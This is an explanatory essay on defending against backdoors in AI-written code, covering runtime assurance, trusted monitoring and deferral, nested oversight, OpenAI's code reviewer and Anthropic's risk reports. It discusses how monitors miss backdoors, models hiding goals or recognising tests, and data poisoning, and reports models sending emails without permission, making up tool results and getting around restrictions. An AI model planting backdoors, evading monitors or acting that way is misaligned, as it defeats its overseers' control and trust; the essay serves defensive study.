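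A later variant doesn't need a verified baseline controller. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021), the decision module checks every proposed plan by simulating it, and stores the last plan that passed. If a new plan fails the check, or the check takes too long, the system follows the stored one. In a simulation of fifteen F-16 aircraft crossing a circle, the unverified controllers alone caused a collision. With the decision module, the aircraft stayed at least 1,500.5 feet apart, above the required 1,500. The fallback controller can therefore be unreliable if the decision module can determine with certainty whether a plan is safe.

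When the conditions hold, the safety guarantee doesn't depend on the advanced component. Wan and colleagues show that developers could retrain it or replace it with a hostile one without weakening the guarantee, as long as the component can't bypass the check. A worse component would only make the system fall back more often.

### Where the comparison with code breaks down

A company that defers to a trusted model uses the same three parts, but nobody has formally verified any of them. The trusted model's test results and limited abilities make deliberate harm unlikely but don't rule it out. The suspicion score, which serves as the decision module, misses some backdoors.

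*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) draws a similar contrast for changes that AI agents propose to cloud computing systems. A Simplex monitor usually checks a formally defined limit, such as a minimum distance. Checking whether a proposed change makes sense requires judging its meaning, and the result is only probabilistic. A company can guarantee that all code is checked before it enters the product, but not that the check gives the right answer.

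Some programming tasks, such as sorting, allow an exact check. *GURU* (2026) applies Simplex to AI agents in engineering, where validated solvers and similar algorithms serve as the verified part. Most coding tasks have no comparable check. A backdoored program can meet its full specification and still do something extra, so the check would have to rule out every unwanted extra behaviour.

Timing is another difference. A rover's sensors can measure how close it is to an obstacle, so the decision module can wait until the last safe moment to switch controllers. A backdoor gives no such warning before it is triggered. And once the rover's baseline controller takes over, the advanced controller no longer affects the brakes, whereas the untrusted model's code stays in the product after the company stops using the model, and the trusted model may have to build on it. A company that switches to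 an always-defer policy halfway through a project therefore still has to worry about backdoors in the earlier code.

Phan and colleagues explain that in the original Simplex design, the baseline controller stays in control permanently once it takes over. If the company copied this, it would defer on every task after its first flag, which would come after about 93 tasks on average and would most likely be a false alarm. Later designs return control when it is safe. In one drone example from *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, the advanced controller resumes once an oncoming aircraft has passed. Score-based deferral returns control at the next task, which is reasonable after an unconfirmed flag but hard to defend after a confirmed backdoor.

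The fallback may also share the advanced component's faults. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that such correlated faults are common in learned components, and that duplicating a component therefore gives limited protection. The nuclear industry has had the same problem with digital control equipment, because a software fault occurs in every identical copy. According to *GURU*, the established defence is to use components of different design. A trusted model from the same developer as the untrusted one may have learned from much of the same data. It could then write the same kinds of insecure code, and if an attacker had poisoned that data, it might have the same backdoor trigger.

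An always-defer policy avoids many of these difficulties because it does not depend on judging individual code changes correctly. Both policies need a trustworthy fallback. Always deferring also requires a reliable way to identify covered tasks, while score-based deferral requires an accurate monitor, which at most companies would be the same trusted model used as the fallback.

### How much usefulness deferring loses

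The company's models complete 80% and 50% of tasks. Whether a 30-point gap is realistic depends on the models and the work. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports results for Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on two coding tests. On SWE-Bench Pro, which uses real problems from public software projects, Fable 5 solved about 80% and Opus 4.8 about 69%. On FrontierCode, where the tasks are harder and solutions must meet the standards of production software, the scores were 29% and 13%.

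Results on a newer version of Terminal-Bench suggest how fast a fallback model can become outdated. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's September results for Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Fable 5, then about three months old, scored 42.0%.

The table shows what would happen if the company's two models had these scores on its 10,000 tasks. The older models stand in for a trusted model only because they are weaker, and nobody has established that any of them deserves trust.

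| | Newer model | Older model | Tasks lost by always deferring | Share of completed work lost | Tasks lost by deferring on 108 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented company | 80% | 50% | 3,000 | 38% | 32 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 | 80% | 69% | about 1,100 | 14% | 12 |
| FrontierCode, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 | 29% | 13% | about 1,600 | 54% | 17 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 | 88% | 83% | about 500 | 6% | 6 |
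| Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 | 56% | 42% | about 1,400 | 25% | 15 |

A company that always deferred to Opus 4.8 would lose about 6% of its completed work if its tasks resembled Terminal-Bench 2.1, and over half if they resembled FrontierCode. Both figures compare the same two generations of model, so a company can't work out its own loss from the models' release dates and has to try the trusted model on its own tasks. Deferring only on 108 flags would lose little work in every row of the table.

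Users' impressions of the newest models are similar. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that Fable 5.2 was not noticeably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but recommended it for difficult, complex or long tasks. Anthropic also said when it launched Fable 5 that the model's lead over its other models grew with the length and complexity of the task.

An average can hide tasks that the weaker model can't do at all. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models helped its engineers complete "otherwise-infeasible software migrations", which are large moves from one system or language to another. This is a developer's account of its own product, but if it is right, a company that always deferred to the weaker model would have to give up such projects.

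The company can complete more tasks by choosing carefully which ones an always-defer rule covers. Suppose 8,000 of its tasks are routine and 2,000 are hard. The untrusted model completes 85% of the routine tasks and 60% of the hard ones, and the trusted model completes 60% and 10%. The overall averages are still 80% and 50%. A rule that covers 500 routine tasks reduces the number completed by 125, while one that covers 500 hard tasks reduces it by 250. If the sensitive code is routine, as a change to a password form might be, always deferring on it means losing fairly few completed tasks.

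The performance lost by deferring to the trusted model also changes over time. It grows with each new untrusted model if the company keeps the same trusted model, and shrinks when the company finds a newer model it can trust.

### The objection that this wastes the stronger model

Deferring to the trusted model on every task amounts to not using the stronger, untrusted model. The developer gets only the trusted model's work and could save money by never running the untrusted one. The policy solves the problem of dishonest code, but it gives up the benefit of the stronger model's extra capability.

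This difficulty also arises in runtime assurance. Mehmood and colleagues write that "achieving only safety is trivial", because a decision module can reject every new plan. So they also prove that their system leaves the advanced controller in charge when all its parts work well. Likewise, a defence against backdoors should get credit only for the safety it provides while still using some of the stronger model's work.

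Always deferring is still a useful baseline. A defence that accepts some backdoors is only worth using if it completes more than 50% of the company's tasks, since one that completes fewer is both less safe and less useful than always deferring. The baseline is also much easier to measure than a monitor's detection rate. The company can estimate the trusted model's usefulness to within about five percentage points by giving it 400 randomly chosen tasks.

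The company can compare the policies by expressing the harm from one backdoor as a number of completed tasks, *L*. With no defence it completes 8,000 tasks and accepts ten backdoors, for a net value of 8,000 − 10*L*. Score-based deferral gives 7,968 − 2*L*, and always deferring gives 5,000. Score-based deferral is therefore better than no defence if *L* is more than 4, and always deferring is best if *L* is more than about 1,480.

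Those limits depend on the 80% detection rate. If the real rate is 40%, the company accepts six backdoors, and always deferring becomes the best policy once *L* exceeds about 495. So if the company believes the rate is between 40% and 80%, it needs a better estimate only when *L* is between roughly 500 and 1,500. Below that range it should use the scores, and above that range it should always defer.

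With a better trusted model, the company should always defer at a lower level of harm from a backdoor. If the trusted model completed 69% of the tasks, like Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, and the monitor still detected 80% of the backdoors, the company should always defer once the harm from a backdoor exceeded the value of about 540 tasks.

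## Which models developers trust, and how they check AI-written code

All three defences assume that the developer can trust some person or model. Trusted monitoring relies on the model that scores the code, and deferring relies on the model that writes the replacement. An audit relies on its inspectors, which may be people or AI tools. Trust in people can also fail, as when an account that had worked on xz Utils for several years added a backdoor to it. But a developer that gets most of its code from AI can't have people read all of it closely, so in practice it has to place much of its trust in a model.

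### Grounds for trusting a model

In its risk reports, Anthropic gives its reasons for thinking particular models are safe to use. The company wrote the reports to estimate risk, but the same reasons apply to choosing a monitor. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, did not consistently pursue dangerous goals. It relied on the record of earlier models, tests of Opus 4.6's behaviour, and the model's limited ability to hide what it was doing. Anthropic thought none of these was enough alone.

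#### Limited ability to act covertly

In its August report, Anthropic uses the term "covert capabilities" for a model's ability to deliberately undermine the checks the company relies on. The usual reason for trusting a weak model is that it would find this hard to do. For example, a model that can't reason at length without writing its reasoning down would find it hard to plan a backdoor without leaving evidence.

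*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post that works through the August report, calls this the most important of Anthropic's eight claims because several of the others depend on it. Anthropic acknowledges in the report's limitations that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

When prompted in a targeted test to complete a suspicious side task during ordinary work, Opus 4.6 was significantly better than earlier models at doing so without attracting attention. Anthropic found this concerning, but not serious enough to undermine its other conclusions.

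#### A record of past use

Many people had used Opus 4.6's predecessors, sometimes for high-stakes work. Anthropic would have expected to see warning signs if one of those models had been consistently pursuing bad goals, and it saw none. The company thought this good record should carry over to Opus 4.6 because its training and abilities were similar to those of Opus 4.5.

Anthropic cautions that this argument won't work for every future model. It only works if the earlier model had similar training, wasn't dramatically less capable than the new one, and people watched it closely enough to notice trouble. Even then, somebody could poison the training data between one model and the next. A model that had decided it couldn't risk getting caught might also do nothing noticeable for many months.

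The value of a clean record therefore depends on how well the model could hide. Suppose a company initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dishonest. If a dishonest model would have a 90% chance of giving itself away during a year of use, a clean year reduces the company's estimate to about 1%. If that chance were only 20%, the estimate would fall only to about 8%. So a clean record and limited covert ability aren't really independent grounds for trust, and a developer that underestimates the model's covert ability will also put too much weight on its record.

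A model used only inside the company also builds up less evidence of how it behaves. Anthropic had no plans to release an internal model it called Model 2, which appeared to be more powerful than its Mythos models, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Staff can watch such a model at work, but it doesn't have millions of outside users who might notice odd behaviour.

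#### Alignment tests and evidence from training

Before releasing a model, Anthropic also audits its behaviour in simulated situations. The audit of Opus 4.6 found no evidence of dangerous, consistently pursued goals, but it did find lesser problems, such as the model sending emails without permission and making up results when a tool failed. Anthropic did not consider the audit comprehensive. In Vending-Bench 2, a test not designed to measure alignment, the model behaved in mildly concerning ways that the audit had not led Anthropic to expect.

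Anthropic also checked whether training could have taught the newer model to seek power. It gave Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, the code for each of the newer model's training tasks and asked it to score from 0 to 100 how strongly the task would encourage power-seeking. The scoring failed to run for a few tasks, and none of the others scored above 18. This result depends on the older model's honesty and judgement.

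Anthropic's attempts to create misaligned models on purpose are also somewhat reassuring. In one project, the researchers had to use heavy-handed training to give a model a hidden goal, then more intensive training to stop it from readily confessing. That suggests a small mistake in ordinary training is unlikely to produce a model that hides a consistent bad goal. But the researchers mostly worked with models from Claude Haiku 3.5 to Claude Sonnet 4, and by April Anthropic thought the results might well not apply to Claude Mythos Preview because it was so much more capable.

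### Trustworthiness against judgement

A better-aligned model can still pose more risk. In its April update, Anthropic rated Mythos Preview's risk higher than that of earlier models, even though it appeared to be the best-aligned model the company had released, because it was more capable, better at getting around restrictions, and worked with less supervision. Developers face a related trade-off when choosing a trusted model. A weaker model can do less harm if the developer is wrong about it, but it may also miss more backdoors.

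The invented company can put this trade-off into numbers. Let *q* be the chance that the monitor is dishonest, and assume that a dishonest monitor lets every backdoor through. If the untrusted model writes *B* backdoors and an honest monitor detects a share *D* of them, the company accepts on average

*B* × [(1 − *q*)(1 − *D*) + *q*].

Suppose an old model detects 60% of backdoors and has a 1% chance of being dishonest, while a newer one detects 80% and has a 5% chance. With ten backdoors, the company would accept about 4.1 on average with the old monitor and 2.4 with the newer one. The newer monitor would remain the better choice until its chance of being dishonest reached about 26%, so on these numbers the company should worry more about how well its monitor detects backdoors than about whether it is honest.

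But that conclusion depends on using the right *q*. The monitor only matters if there are backdoors to catch, so *q* should be the chance that the monitor is dishonest *given that the untrusted model is planting backdoors*. That might still be 5% for a monitor with a different design and different training data. If both models come from the same developer and the same data, whatever corrupted the untrusted model may have corrupted the monitor too, and *q* could be far above 26%. If the two are the same model, it might be close to 100%. A newer model often has more in common with the untrusted one, so the company may have to choose a monitor that catches fewer backdoors but is less likely to share the untrusted model's faults.

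### Nested oversight

If a developer's best trusted model is much weaker than the one it wants to use, the developer could try to close the gap in stages, which Engels and colleagues call nested scalable oversight. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one. If the stronger model turns out to be sound, it becomes trusted and checks the next one up, and so on until the developer reaches the model it wanted.

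Every check has to succeed. If one fails, the developer may promote a dishonest model and then rely on it to judge its successors. With *n* steps whose chances of success are *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, and assuming that the steps are independent, the whole process succeeds with probability

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ.

If each step succeeds 90% of the time, a chain of three steps succeeds 73% of the time and a chain of ten succeeds 35% of the time. But with more steps, each reviewer checks a model only a little stronger than itself, so each step is more likely to succeed. The best number of steps depends on which effect is larger.

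An invented example shows how this works. Suppose the untrusted model is 800 points stronger than the trusted one in general ability, measured in the same kind of Elo points as before. Suppose also that both the skill of writing backdoors and the skill of detecting them rise by one point for every point of general ability, and that reviewers have a 600-point advantage over writers of equal general ability. The Elo formula then gives these results:

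| Number of steps | Gap in general ability at each step | Chance that one step succeeds | Chance that all steps succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 24% | 24% |
| 2 | 400 | 76% | 58% |
| 3 | 267 | 87% | 66% |
| 4 | 200 | 91% | 68% |
| 6 | 133 | 94% | 67% |
| 10 | 80 | 95% | 61% |

Going from one step to four nearly triples the chance of success, but adding more steps lowers it again. Splitting the work into steps helps only because reviewers have the advantage over writers of equal ability. When writers have the advantage, smaller steps don't make up for the extra chances to fail, and Engels and colleagues found that a single step appears to be best.

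#### The 10.0% figure for Backdoor Code

The researchers applied this calculation to their Backdoor Code game, in which one model hides a backdoor in a short program and another tries to flag it. They fitted straight lines to the models' ratings as writers and as reviewers, then used the lines to calculate the chance of success for each number of steps up to 20. For a general gap of 400 points, the best chance of success was 10.0%.

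The 10.0% success rate for nested oversight was calculated from the fitted lines, and nobody tested it by running a chain of reviews. The calculation assumes that every model, including the ones in between, would fall exactly on those lines, and that neither skill ever levels off.

The experiments give a reason to doubt that last assumption. A plan can always use a single step, so if the best plan succeeds 10.0% of the time, a single reviewer facing a writer 400 points stronger can win at most 10.0% of the time. But in the games the researchers ran, even the weakest reviewers won about half the time against the strongest writers. The estimate therefore seems to depend on extending the lines to writers stronger than any in the experiment.

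The lines are probably too pessimistic there, because stronger writers gained only by producing more working backdoors, and that gain is limited. If reviewers always missed 30% of working backdoors, the reviewers' chance of winning could never fall below 70%, and two steps would succeed at least 49% of the time. But future models might also learn to hide backdoors better, which would make the estimate less pessimistic than it looks.

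One round of the game also poorly represents a decision to trust a model, because a developer would look at many pieces of the model's work and could reject it over a single confirmed backdoor. A reviewer that won only 10% of its games would have an 88% chance of catching at least one of 20 independent backdoors. Real checks are unlikely to be fully independent, however, and Engels and colleagues point out that dependence between steps could make errors either build up or shrink.

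The estimate at the same gap was 51.7% for a game in which a judge listens to two models argue opposite sides of a question, hardly better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing. These percentages are therefore hard to compare across tasks. The most useful finding for a developer is probably the general one, that small steps help when reviewers start with an advantage.

The developer also has to repeat the process for each new generation of models. Engels and colleagues give the chance that none of the first *k* rounds has failed as (1 − *f*)^*k*, where *f* is the probability that each round fails. At *f* = 10%, this chance drops below half after seven rounds, which would take 21 months for a company that brought in a new model every three months.

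Anthropic's argument from past use has a similar structure, since each model's good record counts in favour of the next. Anthropic gave this argument less weight than before for Mythos Preview, because that model was a bigger advance over Opus 4.6 than earlier models had been over their predecessors. Adjusting for the size of the step in this way is broadly consistent with the calculation.

### OpenAI's code reviewer

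OpenAI has described a working system in which AI checks AI-written code. In December 2025, Trębacz and colleagues wrote that they had to check the work of code-writing systems because they could not assume the systems were trustworthy or correct. They had trained a model to review code as part of GPT-5-Codex and its successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It reviewed every pull request inside OpenAI, and by October 2025 it was also handling more than 100,000 a day from outside the company.

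OpenAI's automatic code reviewer can search the whole repository and run the code, while most earlier automatic reviewers saw little beyond the changed lines. People judged the comments that different versions of the reviewer made on recent changes to popular open-source projects. GPT-5, which saw only the changed lines, found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. GPT-5-Codex, which had special training, was less likely to make wrong or unimportant comments.

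#### When a comment is worth making

Trębacz and colleagues wanted the reviewer to raise a problem only if the expected benefit was greater than the expected cost. They wrote the value of a comment as

*P*(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − *P*(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Somebody has to spend time checking a review comment, whether or not it is right. A wrong comment also does other damage, for instance by leading people to ignore the reviewer. Even a correct comment may not be worth making, such as one about a typo in someone's private research notes.

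Suppose checking a comment takes an hour, a false alarm does harm equal to losing another 15 minutes, and fixing an ordinary bug early saves five hours. The comment is then worth making only if it has at least a 24% chance of being right.

OpenAI favoured precision over recall, accepting that the reviewer would miss some real problems so that more of its comments would be right. It reasoned that people bypass a slow or noisy tool and so lose its protection. Developers can instruct the reviewer to report only the most certain and serious problems or to share as many findings as possible. These instructions act like a threshold that developers can set for each project.

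The same formula gives a much lower threshold for backdoors. If a backdoor would create 1,000 hours of work for the company, a flag is worth inspecting even if it has only about a one in 800 chance of being real. The invented company's flags, at 7% precision, would be worth inspecting if a backdoor would create more than about 17 hours of work. So OpenAI's preference for precision makes sense for a tool that mostly finds ordinary bugs, but a company worried about deliberate backdoors should accept many more false alarms, at least in its sensitive code.

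OpenAI makes the opposite choice when it trains code-writing models. The automated checks used in training try to catch as many mistakes as possible, and false alarms don't matter much. These checks can also use extra information about the task, whereas the reviewer often has to guess what the programmer intended. Trębacz and colleagues therefore treat training checks and code review as separate jobs. If one checker did both, the code-writing model might also learn to score well with it in ways that made later review worse.

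#### What happened to the comments

The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Of those comments, 46% led to code changes, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests written by people. OpenAI took the similar figures as a sign that the reviewer was about as effective on its own model's code as on people's code.

These figures measure how often people acted on a comment, which is only loosely related to how often the reviewer was right. People may ignore a correct comment or make a harmless change in response to a wrong one. The seven-point difference could mean that the reviewer raises more false alarms about AI-written code, or that people take less care over code they didn't write. Neither figure measures how many problems the reviewer missed, so a backdoor it didn't mention would leave both unchanged.

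The reviewer also comments far too often to serve as a backdoor alarm as it stands. At a rate of 36%, it would comment on 3,600 of the invented company's 10,000 changes, while the company's monitor would flag 108. Most of those comments would be about ordinary bugs, so the company would need a separate score for suspected backdoors.

Some other evidence suggests that the tool is useful. Fewer of OpenAI's merged changes needed bug fixes later, and more than 80% of the reactions to its comments were positive. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk, because a team might start to treat a review without comments as a guarantee.

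#### The same model on both sides

In this system, the same underlying model writes and reviews the code. If OpenAI doesn't trust the model to write code honestly, it has no obvious reason to trust it to review code honestly. So although the system resembles trusted monitoring, the reviewer isn't a trusted model by the definitions used here.

One practical benefit of this arrangement is that the reviewer improves whenever the writer does. That probably makes it worthwhile for accidental bugs, because even the original author often finds mistakes on a fresh look. But for deliberate backdoors, the chance *q* that the monitor is dishonest when the writer is dishonest may be very high. Trębacz and colleagues say they watch for signs of the model learning to game or avoid its own checks. They have no clean way to measure this directly, so they rely on indirect evidence such as the comparison between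 46% and 53%.

### Is checking cheaper than writing?

Both OpenAI's reviewer and trusted monitoring in general are more attractive if checking code takes less effort than writing it. Trębacz and colleagues argue that it does, because a model often has to search through many possibilities to write a correct change, while a reviewer usually needs only to form and test a few specific suspicions. The reviewer can show that a change is wrong with a single input that makes the program fail.

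In one test, GPT-5.1-Codex used different amounts of compute to look for code problems that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. Even with a small fraction of the compute used to write the code, it found a large share of the serious problems. Extra compute mostly helped it judge how confident to be and raise fewer false alarms.

If the argument holds for backdoors, a developer could make up for a trusted model's weakness by letting it work longer on each change, which would ease the tension between trust and judgement. Some of the AI agents that searched compiled programs for backdoors did improve a lot at higher effort settings.

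However, the test contained only problems that somebody had already found, so it couldn't show how the reviewer would do on problems that everyone had missed. When the reviewer had less computing power, its results also fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code. The saving may therefore be smallest on the code that developers most want to check.

Proving a change safe is harder than proving it wrong, because it requires ruling out harmful behaviour under every condition. A reviewer with a small budget can check the obvious places and report finding no problems, but the developer learns little from that.

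The Backdoor Code game partly supports both sides, since reviewers started with an advantage that shrank as models improved. A model that is cheap to run also may not be able to understand the code. If a weak model misses a subtle flaw because it lacks the relevant knowledge, having it read the change ten times will probably produce ten similar mistakes.

### Anthropic's monitoring and code review

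Anthropic has more AI-written code to check than it used to. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into production in May 2026, up from a few percent in February 2025. The headline of The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* gives a higher figure. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) quotes Anthropic's August report, which describes the share less precisely as a "large majority" of merged production code.

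The total amount of code has also grown. The Decoder reports that in the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's developers each produced about eight times as much code as before coding agents arrived. Anthropic says this almost certainly exaggerates the gain in productivity. In a March survey of 130 employees, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview increased output fourfold. But the amount of code matters more for review than its value. If people spent the same total time reading code as before, a change that once got an hour of review would now get seven and a half minutes. Anthropic also judged that in late 2025 Claude's code was somewhat worse than its staff's.

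Anthropic's 2026 risk reports describe several layers of checking. One is offline monitoring, in which an automated system reads records of what the company's AI agents have already done, and people follow up on what it flags. An earlier model is a natural choice for reading these records, because Anthropic believes that its models up to Opus 4.6 could not have reliably hidden consistent bad goals across heavy use. It is less sure about newer models.

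Anthropic also uses AI to help review pull requests, which it classes as a blocking measure because it can stop a change before it takes effect. The company limits what its agents can reach by running some of them in isolated environments and using classifiers that can block particular actions. Staff who work with the models every day may also notice odd behaviour.

Both the offline monitoring and the pull request review resemble trusted monitoring. Offline monitoring is a form of catch-and-contain, while the review works like a filter. The tests that Anthropic runs before releasing a model resemble upfront auditing, except that they check the model instead of a sample of its code.

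Deferring to a trusted model seems to play a much smaller part. In April, Anthropic staff were using Mythos Preview, the company's most capable model, for research, model training, security work and safeguards, which would be among the first areas to cover under an always-defer policy. Anthropic did not let the model manage access controls, however. That restriction works like a narrow always-defer rule, because a person or another system has to do the job no matter how harmless the model's request looks.

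#### How the layers are supposed to add up

Anthropic estimates risk from how likely a model is to attempt something harmful and how likely the attempt is to succeed. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that the August report uses a more detailed calculation. For each type of misalignment, Anthropic multiplies the chance that it exists by the harm it would be expected to cause and by the share of that harm the safeguards would fail to prevent.

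For most harm that the company could still reverse, the argument that safeguards would work depends on four claims. A model would probably need several attempts, many of those attempts would probably happen where the company is monitoring, the monitoring would probably detect at least one, and the company would probably respond in time. As with nested oversight, the probabilities multiply, so if each claim independently had a 90% chance of being true, there would be a 66% chance that all four were true. The first claim would be false for a model that needed only one attempt.

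The blog post's author was glad that Anthropic had tried to formalise the risks but found many of the arguments "hand-wavy". In several, Anthropic reasons that it would have seen evidence of a problem if there were one, and it hasn't. This is reasonable if models can't hide such evidence, so the conclusions depend heavily on the claim about covert capabilities.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, makes a similar objection. The evidence that models lack covert capabilities comes largely from tests, and a model that had those capabilities might also recognise the tests. Mowshowitz still thinks the claim is probably true for now, but has a more practical doubt about the chain of safeguards. Anthropic already sees and tolerates some milder misbehaviour, so even if monitoring flagged a dangerous attempt, Anthropic might misjudge it as more of the same, much as a reviewer might look at a backdoored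 change and approve it.

Mowshowitz also doubted that ruling out the eight pathways to catastrophe in Anthropic's report would rule out everything else. Anthropic had thought about those eight in advance and prepared for them, so they aren't a fair sample of what might go wrong. Despite these objections, Mowshowitz agreed with the overall rating of "low". The report rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, which includes data poisoning, as "low" by itself, so the overall rating can't be lower than that.

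#### Outside reviews

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's assessments. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of the Opus 4.6 assessment and other materials. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the assessment generally presented its evidence clearly but would have benefited from more analysis in places. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that outside testing has found gaps in Anthropic's monitoring.

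The part of the August report that covers misalignment, including code backdoors, got a lighter review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during the process. Reviewers who have only a company's own account can judge whether its conclusions follow from its evidence, but they can't check whether that evidence is accurate or complete.

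METR had much more access, including extensive non-public data, when it reviewed the August report's section on AI models speeding up research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for this kind of risk. The disagreement over the threshold bears on how far to rely on a developer's own assessment of its models, though it wasn't about backdoors.
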